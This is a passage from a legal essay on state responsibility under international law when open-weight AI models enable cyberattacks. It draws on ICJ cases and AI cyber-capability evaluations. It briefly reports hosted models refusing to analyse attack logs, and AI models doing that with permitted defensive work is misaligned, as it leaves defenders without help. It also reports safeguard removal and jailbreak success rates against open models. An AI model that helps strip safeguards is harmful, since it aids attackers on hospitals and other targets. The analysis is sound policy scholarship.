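In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia had given those forces substantial political, military and financial support. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, the International Court of Justice (2007) found that the genocide was not Serbia's own act and that Serbia was not an accomplice to it. But it held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide.

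That duty came from Article I of the Genocide Convention. The Court said it was not deciding whether states have a general duty to prevent other people's wrongs, so C can use its reasoning but cannot cite the judgment as the source of A's duty. Under that reasoning, it is enough that a state knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger that the crime would be committed, even if it was not certain. A state that breaches the duty cannot defend itself by showing that its best efforts would have failed, because, as the Court pointed out, several states, each doing its part, might succeed where one alone could not.

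The Court's first measure of diligence, how far the state could influence the people likely to commit the crime, is much less helpful to C. The Court assessed that influence by looking at distance, political and other links, and what international law allowed the state to do. Serbia had closer links with the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the Convention had, and the Court had ordered it in 1993 to make sure that forces under its influence did not commit genocide. A, by contrast, may never have heard of the group in B.

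Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, criticised this test as much vaguer than the traditional test of jurisdiction. He also objected that the Court never showed what Serbia should have done in the few days of the killing. A would make the same objection. If C complains that A failed to restrain the group, C will have difficulty naming any measure A could have taken.

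In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the Court held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' abuses in Ituri, a district in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that Ugandan troops had occupied. It also held Uganda responsible for its lack of vigilance in preventing abuses there by others, including rebel groups acting on their own account. Uganda had this duty of vigilance because it controlled Ituri as an occupier, and the law of military occupation requires an occupier to keep public order. A governs no part of B, so it has no such duty there.

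Uganda's counterclaim in the same case is more relevant. Uganda complained that the Congo, then called Zaire, had for years tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels on its side of the border. The Court accepted that a state must not tolerate such groups but rejected this part of the counterclaim. The rebels had operated in mountains where the central government had almost no presence, nearly 2,000 kilometres from the capital, and the Court found that the government's inaction did not amount to toleration. If Zaire did not have to answer for rebels on its own territory whom it could not reach, state A can hardly have to answer for failing to police criminals in state B.

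### Fuel burned abroad

C will do better with cases about supplying a product that other people use. The Court's 2025 climate opinion listed fossil fuel production, fossil fuel consumption and the licensing of exploration among the conduct that may be wrongful. A producing country therefore cannot assume that the whole duty falls on the countries where people burn its fuel. But the Court did not decide how far a producing country is responsible for its exports, and it was interpreting climate treaties as well as customary law.

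The European Court of Human Rights dealt with exports more directly in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, in October 2025. In 2016 Norway had awarded ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six individuals complained that it had not first properly assessed the effects on the climate, including those of burning the fuel abroad.

The judges held that a state must have an adequate assessment, made in good faith and based on the best available science, before it authorises petroleum production. The assessment must at least quantify the expected emissions, including those from combustion abroad. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their climate obligations and consult the public while all options are still open. Norway still won, because its law required a further approval before production could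 begin and the judges accepted that the full assessment could wait until then.

Norway owed its duty to individuals, under the right to respect for private and family life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so C could not simply adopt their claim. But the judgment is an example of a court requiring a government to assess what people abroad will do with a product before allowing companies to supply it. This supports C's narrower complaint that A never had anyone assess the release. Norway won because its officials could still refuse approval later. That reasoning would not help A much, because there is no later approval stage once a developer has published the weights.

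The comparison with oil is limited because oil is normally burned, which produces emissions whoever the customer is. Most users of a model harm nobody, and the harm in the running case required a crime. A court could accept that A must assess the foreseeable uses of a model without accepting that A is responsible for the criminal ones.

### Whether the attackers' choice breaks the chain of causation

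No court or tribunal in these cases treated someone else's free choice as cancelling a duty to prevent harm. A duty to prevent armed raids or massacres concerns what other people may choose to do, so it would require almost nothing if their choices ended it. Premise 2 of C's argument is therefore fairly secure on this point, provided that C can first establish a duty that covers the release.

Causation is harder for C. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide without asking whether Serbia could have stopped it. The Court asked that only when it considered compensation, for which Bosnia had to show with sufficient certainty that the genocide "would in fact have been averted" if Serbia had complied. The Court was not satisfied of this, so it declared the breach but awarded Bosnia no money.

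Under the same test, C would have to show that the attack on its hospitals would not have happened if A had required tests, delayed the release or forbidden it. Whether the group could have used another model is critical to showing this, even if it makes no difference to whether A breached its duty.

Gattini thought the judgment contradicted itself because, if Serbia's inaction was not a cause of the genocide, the Court had no basis for finding that Serbia had failed to prevent it. He added that an omission can be one of several causes, and that the Court should have asked which part of the damage Serbia's omission had caused. His second point is stronger, because the first relied on the Court's view in 2007 that a state breaches this kind of duty only when the event happens. The 2025 opinion removed that condition for the no-harm rule, so a court can now find a breach first and consider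 causation separately without contradicting itself.

Tests other than the Srebrenica one are also available. According to Gattini, international practice has no single accepted standard of causation. Arbitrators from common law countries tend to ask whether the damage was proximate, and those from civil law countries whether it would have happened without the wrongful act, or whether that act was of a kind likely to produce it. Under another theory, from German law, damage counts if it results from the risk that the rule was meant to guard against, and someone can cause it by increasing the risk that third parties will do wrong. C would much prefer this theory, because if the no-harm rule requires A to guard against misuse of dangerous models, an attack with such a model is the risk in question.

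Gattini suggests that the same theory explains the *Naulilaa* award of 1928. German troops had attacked Portuguese posts in Angola, and a local uprising followed. The arbitrators allowed Portugal some compensation for the uprising because Germany should have foreseen it, even though the rebels had decided for themselves to revolt.

In a March 2026 blog post on states' own AI-enabled cyber operations, Marques also relies on foreseeability. He distinguishes factual causation (the harm would not have occurred without the conduct) from legal causation (the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). He argues that when hostile outsiders exploit a well-known weakness in an AI system, a state can hardly call this an unforeseeable intervening act, and that only very sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. Removing a model's refusals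 is neither, so the argument would favour C if it applied. But Marques is discussing a state that deploys a system itself, and a court could reasonably expect more foresight from that state than from one that regulates a private publisher.

In *Duties Owed* (2017), Walton departs further from the traditional approach by proposing that a state should be liable for significant cross-border harm from cyberattacks even without a separate breach of international law. The link between the activity and the harm must be proximate but, following an earlier study of transboundary damage, need not be physical. Her proposal covers state-sponsored attacks. In the running case, no state sponsored the attack, and A would deny that the link was proximate.

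The Court has loosened its approach since 2007. When it set the compensation Uganda owed the Congo in 2022, it accepted that the required causal link can vary with the rule breached and the nature of the injury. For damage in occupied Ituri, it required Uganda to prove that a particular injury was not caused by its failure as occupier. In the 2025 opinion, it said the link between one state's conduct and climate damage was more tenuous than for local pollution, but not impossible to prove on the facts of a given case. C should still expect the ordinary burden of proof, because the Court reversed it for Ituri on the basis of Uganda's control of the district.

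### Compensation when there are several causes

If C proves causation, A might ask to pay only a share, arguing that the attackers were far more to blame. The State Responsibility Articles offer little support for this argument. Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury caused by the wrongful act. In its commentary, the Commission wrote that international practice does not support reducing the amount merely because another cause contributed to the damage. It relied on *Corfu Channel*, where Albania had to pay £843,947 although it had not been shown to have laid the mines. The Commission thought the rule should apply with even more force when the other cause is the act of private individuals.

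Members of the Commission disagreed about this. Gattini recounts that Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who led the work on state responsibility for some years, wanted to reduce a state's liability proportionally whenever there were concurrent causes. James Crawford, who later took over, rejected any general reduction. The final commentary mostly follows Crawford but makes an exception where one cause alone produced an identifiable part of the damage. If the attackers also used stolen passwords to take money from a hospital's bank account, without help from the model, A would not have to pay for that loss.

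If B knowingly sheltered the group, A and B would each answer for their own failures. When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets an injured state claim against each of them, but not recover more than its total loss. When separate wrongs contribute to the same damage, each state's responsibility instead depends on its own conduct and obligations, according to the Commission's commentary. In 2022 the Court accepted that one actor may have to make full reparation, and that judges should sometimes divide responsibility for the damage. It awarded the Congo $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people.

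The nineteenth-century arbitrators required less proof of causation than the modern Court does. They held Britain responsible for everything the *Shenandoah* did after it left Melbourne, without asking how much damage it would have done with a smaller crew. But they limited the losses they would compensate, rejecting the cost of pursuing the cruisers by three votes to two and lost future earnings unanimously. A popular history, *The Treaty of Washington*, records that they had already ruled out America's indirect claims in June 1872. C could therefore expect to find it harder to recover wider economic losses than the cost of repairing its hospitals' systems.

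A has a better argument for reducing compensation under Article 39, which takes account of negligence by the injured state or by anyone for whom it claims. If C's hospitals had left a known weakness open for a year after a free fix became available, A could ask for a reduction on that ground. It could not ask for one simply because criminals exploited the weakness.

### Helping another state commit a wrong

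A separate rule governs whether State A is an accomplice. Article 16 of the State Responsibility Articles makes a state responsible when it aids or assists another state in a wrongful act, knows the circumstances, and would itself have acted unlawfully by doing the same thing. The International Court of Justice accepted in the Srebrenica case that this rule reflects customary law.

Article 16 does not apply to the running case because the attackers are a private group. If B's army had used the model against the hospitals instead, C would have to show that the help came from A itself, but A did not publish the model. Even if a government laboratory had published it, C would need to show that A knew what B's army was going to do. The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the wrongful act, and publishing a file that anyone can download is weak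 evidence of that intent.

The Court found that Serbia had not been an accomplice, mainly because nobody had proved that its leaders knew of the decision to commit genocide while they were still sending aid. Complicity requires active help given with full knowledge, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing about a serious danger that it should have recognised. C should therefore keep to the no-harm rule, because accusing A of complicity would also require proof of A's knowledge, which C probably could not provide.

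### Whether anything was still within State A's reach

A can best use the older cases by pointing out what the losing states could still control. The *Alabama* lay in a Liverpool dock while the Americans protested, and later called at British colonial ports. The mines were in Albania's waters. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, and Uganda's army was in charge of Ituri. Where the state had lost control or never had it, as with the rebels in Zaire, the claim failed. The group in B and the copy of the model on its computers are both outside A's territory, and A has no control or influence over either.

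The debate about due diligence in cyberspace helps A. Kreuzer finds widespread support for a duty to act against harmful operations that are under way or about to begin, but more reluctance about a duty to notify other states, which he regards as only beginning to emerge. He describes the disclosure of software weaknesses as a matter of developing best practice. He does see states converging on a minimum standard for cybercrime laws, which is a duty to prepare in advance, but those laws target people who commit attacks rather than companies that publish software.

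C replies that A should be judged on the release itself, which A knew about beforehand and could control. Britain could not control the *Alabama* on the high seas either, but the arbitrators faulted it for what it had failed to do before the ship sailed. They also found its later efforts to catch the ship inadequate, and held that these could not release Britain from a responsibility it had already incurred. The climate cases follow similar reasoning, since a government can regulate a producer at home even though it cannot regulate every customer abroad.

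This is a good answer to the claim that A could do nothing, but a less complete answer to what A had reason to do. The British government had specific warnings about a ship built for war, whereas A may have had only a general expectation that some users would be criminals. If A's officials had seen credible test results showing that this model could carry out serious attacks with its refusals removed, the *Alabama* would be a strong precedent for C. Without such results, or some other warning that A should have followed up, A could argue that it did no more than Britain did when it let the *Sea King* leave port.

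## What a release adds when similar models are already available

Suppose State C has persuaded a court that the no-harm rule covers the release and that the attackers' choice did not end State A's duty. State A might next argue that the attackers did not need its model, because other developers had published models that were nearly as good. The group in State B would have used one of those, and the hospitals' systems would still have gone down. State A is now disputing premise 3, that the release added significantly to the risk. Whether it did depends mostly on evidence about models.

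### Marginal risk and its baseline

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. It defined the term by comparing a release with "existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies" and allowed that a release could lower a risk.

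What a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with a world without AI, almost any capable model adds a lot. Compared with the best hosted models, a new open model may add no ability, but it removes the provider who could refuse a request or close an account. Compared with the best open model already published, it may add very little. A will choose that last comparison if it can. In the running case, the fairest baseline is what this group could otherwise have obtained and used, which may be quite different for an experienced gang than for a teenager.

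The baseline also rises with each more capable release. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. Suppose eight developers in a row each publish a model that completes 10% more attacks than the best one before it. Each developer can accurately say that its model added only 10%, but the eighth model completes more than twice as many attacks as the best model available before the first release.

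In 2026, an article in Lawfare endorsed the view that "the genie is out of the bottle", citing Kimi 2.5, an open model released that January, as an example. Evaluators had found that model competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By September, an open model could build complete exploits by itself.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier hosted ones. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technical person with little security experience to those suited to someone with ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about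 as well as the best hosted models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap between open and hosted models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

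A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add to the risk if it lets a group attempt many more attacks for the same money. At advertised rates, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the hosted models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks, and they lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected real network. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. Barry's newer estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and places the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Its method differs from AISI's, so the small difference between their figures does not show that the gap has widened again.

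Scores for general ability are a poor substitute for scores on hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on a general index when its weights came out in November. If its hacking ability was further behind, a lawyer for C who relied on that number would overstate what the model could do to a hospital.

The gap between open and hosted models helps A less than it might expect, because it measures how long an ability had existed on providers' servers before anyone could download it. To count a hosted model as a substitute, A would have to show that the group could have got past the provider's controls. There is some evidence that attackers can. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, with ten training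 examples, for less than 20 cents. But that model is old, and a provider that notices such an attempt can still cut the user off.

### Comparing one open model with the next

A's defence depends on how its model compares with the best open model already available. The clearest public comparison of this kind concerns Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model.

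UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave the models 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored how far each got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model for hacking, scored 24%. On the 32-step network that AISI had used before, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Only four public models, all hosted, had completed it in earlier tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

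If Kimi K3's developer were based in A, these figures would count against A, because the model was measurably better than the best open alternative. The evaluators judged it capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone gave it access, and some hospitals would fit that description. A would point out that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious level of exploit, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. Those models averaged 76.2% overall, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have obtained the same performance.

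The evaluators called their results preliminary. With only ten attempts on one simulated network, chance could have affected the results considerably. A court also could not determine from an average score whether C's hospitals would have withstood an attack using GLM-5.2 but not one using Kimi K3. If the attackers got in through an old, well-known weakness, either model might have been enough.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, seems to have been a larger step. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against the safeguarded Claude models the researchers tried. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased the abilities available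 to malicious actors, while also helping defenders. They work for Anthropic, which sells hosted models and competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiment does not show that an older open model would have failed at the same task. A would want evidence of that before giving up its defence.

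### What attackers have done so far

In February 2026, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

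Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had taken automated tools that security professionals built to test their clients' defences, and combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to hosted models. One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

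Both sides in the running case could quote the NCSC. A would cite the resellers as evidence that some attackers can do without open models, along with the agency's view that the tools provide no new capability. C would cite the agency's finding that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. That finding supports C on risk, because a group that can test every entry point in a thousand hospitals' networks is more likely to find one that is unprotected.

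The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models or which models were used. GLM-5.3 was available by the middle of September, but so were the automated tools and many other models, so the timing proves little. To link an attack to A's release, C would need evidence from the attackers' computers or from the tools they left behind. It would also need to know what the attackers would have used instead, which seized files are unlikely to show.

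### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

If the group in B had tried to make a pathogen instead, the best public evidence on how much AI models would have helped is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

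Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 others (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

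So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not prove that AI gave no help, but it does show that test scores can greatly overstate how useful a model is in practice. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This lesson applies less to hacking, where a model can carry out the steps itself and does not depend on a novice's manual skill.

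The trial's comparison was also between AI and the internet. Hong and colleagues used hosted models from three American companies, with their safety filters off, and did not test whether publishing one more model would have made a difference. A can argue indirectly that if models of that generation gave novices only modest help beyond the internet, one such model probably gave them even less help beyond a similar model they already had. The argument is weaker for a release in late 2026, because the trial used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

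### How long the attackers would have waited

Even a perfect comparison of two models does not show how soon attackers would have obtained the alternative. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this delay. In this model, without the release, each group of attackers obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, by stealing one, buying access through intermediaries, or waiting for a foreign developer to publish one. This happens at a constant rate of λ per year, so the group's average wait is 1/λ years and the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt).

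The release makes a difference only if the group would otherwise still be waiting. If the model gives the group an ability worth q, the release therefore adds an average of q·e^(−λt) to what the group can do at time t. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of about a year, and at 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. Opportunists, who would misuse a free model but would not try hard to find one, have a rate close to zero. The table assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone.

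| Group | Rate (λ) | Added after one month | Added after one year | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 0.92q | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.94q | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunists | about 0 | about q | about q | about q |

A would cite the one-year column, where the release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers. C would point to the opportunists, who gain nearly the full value however much time passes, and to the first month, when hardly anyone would have had a substitute. The ranking of attackers and defenders is also sensitive to the assumptions. Commey's own baseline assumes the model is somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which changes the one-year figures to about 0.43 and 0.47. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do, so the release adds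 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders.

Commey describes the rates as illustrative assumptions. Commey also warns that the gap between release dates differs from the time a particular group needs to find a substitute, so the rates cannot be calculated directly from AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months. Commey's model assumes that groups find substitutes independently. But when a developer publishes a rival open model, which is the kind of substitute A refers to, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Commey's model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, and its basic form assumes that everyone can use a released model immediately. In practice, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, and a small gang would probably have to rent them.

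The figures also don't measure whether a release does more good than harm. Working that out would require multiplying each group's gain by the harm or protection it produces, counting the opportunists, and adding any lasting losses. Defenders may gain less from a model than attackers do. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. But a model they could run themselves helped defenders after an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Hosted models refused to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the company's staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

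Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping control permanently in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. When Commey widened the range, the share for permanent control rose to 32.3%. Even a release that benefits the world as a whole could put C's hospitals at significant risk.

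### "It would have happened anyway" as a legal defence

The defence that similar models were already available has some force on the question of significant risk. If a true equivalent was already free to download, A's release hardly changed the chance of an attack on C, since a gang that has one model gains little from the other. An equivalent would have to be about as good at the same kind of attack, as cheap to run and as easy to strip of its refusals. The Prevention Articles do not mention comparing an activity with its rivals, and C could argue that the owner of a second smelter cannot defend it by pointing out that the first one already pollutes the valley. That argument works for smelters because the second adds its fumes to the first's, but the risks from two equivalent models do not add up in the same way.

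The informed observer judges the risk at the time of the release, so A can rely on models that were already public, and perhaps on any that were clearly about to appear, but not on one that nobody expected. When Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the general index that Raschka used, had been available for almost four weeks. The United States would therefore have the start of a defence if someone misused Ergo. China would not have this defence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because no better open model was available when Moonshot published it. Both governments would still need figures for hacking specifically, since the index is a general one.

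If the added risk was significant, the defence helps A much less on the question of breach. Under the Srebrenica judgment, a state cannot excuse a breach by arguing that its best efforts would have failed. The availability of other models can still reduce how much A had to do, because the due diligence required is proportionate to the risk. If a model adds little risk, a competent comparison with the models already available might be enough.

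A government that never made such a comparison is in a weaker position, but its lawyers can still commission one after the attack. Because the test of risk is objective, a result in the government's favor could defeat C's main claim, leaving C only the narrower complaint that the government made no assessment beforehand.

The defence is strongest against a claim for compensation. The Srebrenica test depends on what would have happened if A had taken proper care, so models published after A's count too. On Commey's illustrative rate, a sophisticated group that attacked one month after the release would have had only about an 8% chance of finding a substitute by then, compared with 61% after a year. C's claim is therefore strongest if the attack came soon after the release and the attackers would not have known where else to look.

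C might also recover part of its loss. If a weaker model would have let the group shut down two hospitals, and A's model let it shut down ten, C can argue that A's failure caused the other eight shutdowns. A court that accepted a looser test of legal causation, such as whether A's failure increased the risk of this kind of crime, might not need to compare the models so closely.

### If every state makes the same argument

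Suppose five states each let a developer publish an equivalent model in the same month, and a group uses the one from state A to harm another state. State A argues that withholding its model would have changed nothing, because four others were available. Any of the other four states could have argued the same if the group had used its model, but if all five had withheld their models, the group would have had none of them.

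Gomes gives A some support by arguing that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain the spread of open models and may push users into less supervised channels. The evidence for this is mostly about other kinds of evasion. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Neither shows that a criminal group would quickly have found another equally good model if it had been denied the first.

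The Srebrenica reasoning already prevents the five states from excusing a breach in this way, provided each of them owed the duty. C could go further and ask the court to use as its baseline the models that would have been available if every state had taken proper care. Only models that other governments had allowed after serious testing would then count in A's favour. This would stop states from relying on each other's failures, but it would be hard to apply because the court would have to judge the conduct of governments that are not parties to the case.

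This baseline fits compensation less well, because the test there is factual. C's better argument is that the group actually used A's model. Even a concurrent cause would not normally reduce what A owes, and the four unused models contributed nothing to the attack. A would answer that this argument assumes A's failure was a cause, which C has to prove. If the court requires C to show that the attack would not have happened without A's failure, C may recover nothing from any of the five.

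The first state to release a model with a new ability cannot defend itself by saying that similar models were already available, but a state that follows a month later can. If courts accepted this defence without limit, the safest course for a cautious government would be to wait for another country to go first and then let its own developers publish anything up to the same level.

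## What follows from the fact that a release cannot be undone

The first state to allow the release of a model with a new ability takes the greatest risk of a mistake, because nobody can withdraw the model if the tests missed something. People often call open-weight release irreversible for this reason. "Irreversible" covers three separate facts, about copies, use and fixes, and each affects a different part of State C's claim.

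### Copies, use and fixes

Nobody can recall the copies. This mainly limits what a court could usefully order after the event.

Nobody can monitor every use of a released model either, as Zhang notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). State A may therefore never learn that a group in State B is preparing an attack, and State C may struggle to prove later which model the group used.

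Finally, the developer cannot force users to install fixes. It can publish a safer version, but a criminal who has removed a model's refusals has no reason to install a version that restores them. Makers of other products lose only some of these forms of control. The maker of an online game, for instance, cannot retrieve every copy, but it can block old versions from its servers until players update them.

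*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models from which someone has deliberately removed every safeguard. Hundreds of these are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. The numbers show how easily people make such versions, but not how many people run them or how soon the first one appeared. The timing would matter most to a court deciding whether A could have acted in time.

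Even after a permanent release, not everyone can run the model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for Kimi K3, and a group that has to rent them must go through a cloud company, which can check who its customers are and cut them off. Whoever runs the data centre therefore has some control over how the model is used. That control will weaken as hardware gets cheaper and as other people publish compressed versions of the models. Attackers also need enough skill to set the model up and direct it at a target.

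The harm may be easier to undo than the release. C's hospitals can restore their systems from backups and rebook most of the cancelled operations, though they can do nothing for the patients who died. A model can also become less dangerous while copies of it remain, as hospitals fix the kinds of weakness it is good at exploiting.

### When the breach occurs

Suppose the developer publishes the weights in March, A accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice for events from June onwards, and the attack happens in September. C can take A to the Court if A's wrong occurred in September, but not if it was complete in March. The date would also matter if A had joined a treaty on AI in June, because a state can breach only an obligation that binds it at the time.

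Article 14 of the State Responsibility Articles contains three rules on the timing of a breach. A single completed act breaches an obligation when the state performs it, even if the effects continue. A continuing act is a breach for as long as it goes on and remains unlawful. A state with a duty to prevent a particular event breaches that duty when the event occurs.

Under the rule about events, A would not be in breach until the group attacked the hospitals. The Court applied that rule to the duty to prevent genocide in the Srebrenica case, but added that a state must start acting as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. But under the 2025 climate opinion, a state can breach the no-harm rule even if no harm follows, so A's failure was already wrongful in March.

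The answer is clearest for the duty to assess the risk. A has to do this before the release, so it breaches the duty once the developer uploads the weights without an assessment. The Court decided a similar point in 2015, in a case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It held that Costa Rica had broken general international law by building a road along a border river without first assessing the effects, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. This is a better precedent for C's narrower complaint than *Pulp Mills* because the duty came from custom rather than a treaty, though the case still concerned the environment.

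By contrast, if A fails in its duty to have laws and enforcement because it has no system for reviewing releases, that failure continues until it adopts one. In the example, C could therefore bring the part of this complaint that concerns the period after June. But C would have trouble connecting that part with the attack, because a law that A passed in July would have come too late to stop a release in March.

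C might try to avoid the problem by arguing that the breach continues for as long as copies circulate. That argument conflicts with Article 14, because the spread of copies is an effect of the release rather than a continuing breach. The Trail smelter, by contrast, emitted new fumes every day, and Canada could have made the company reduce them at any time.

### What prevention requires before any harm

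Solar geoengineering raises the same problem of timing. Under one proposal, aircraft would continually spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The particles might also disrupt the monsoon and damage the ozone layer, and the countries that suffered might not be the ones that sent the aircraft. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) sets out three ways to interpret the duty of prevention when such a technology has not yet hurt anyone.

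On the strictest reading, states must give up the technology unless they can rule out harm abroad. A middle reading allows the technology if the state follows safeguards, mostly procedural ones such as openness and a prior assessment. On the weakest reading, a state may go ahead if it takes some care to limit the side effects. Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened.

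Sulyok wrote in May 2025 that no judgment had yet found a state in breach of the duty without material harm, though scholars thought such a breach was possible. The 2015 ruling on Costa Rica's road looks like an exception, at least for the duty to assess environmental impact. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice endorsed the scholars' view in its climate opinion, without applying it to any particular state.

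The strictest reading does not suit AI models well. Some scientists expect that spraying would inevitably harm some regions, whereas most people who download a model harm nobody. Sulyok also relies on a remark in the Srebrenica judgment that a state cannot have met a duty to prevent something if it actively took part in it. That is a strong argument against a government that sends up the aircraft, but A neither published the model nor attacked anyone.

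The middle reading is more promising for C, but Sulyok points out a weakness in it. In 2021 the International Law Commission adopted guidelines under which states should conduct geoengineering with prudence and caution, transparently, and after an assessment. It is hard to say what prudence means for a given project, and C would have the same difficulty with a given model.

Safeguards also have to come earlier for a model than for geoengineering. A government that regretted spraying could ground the aircraft (although a sudden stop would cause rapid warming), but it would have no comparable way to halt a model it had released. If A orders an assessment a month after the upload, the results may help it warn other states, but they will come too late to affect the decision to publish.

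### Duties after the upload

Suppose A was careful and allowed the release after tests of the model found nothing alarming. Six months later, a researcher discovers a simple technique that makes the model far better at breaking into networks.

In its work on the Prevention Articles, the International Law Commission gave the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes dangerous because of an earthquake, so that continuing to operate it is an activity involving risk. The Commission added that new scientific knowledge might reveal a weakness in a structure that had seemed sound. The researcher has done something close to that here. A state's duty continues after it authorises an activity, and it must keep looking for such risks. C would have to persuade a court that the same reasoning applies to a release, since the Articles probably do not cover one.

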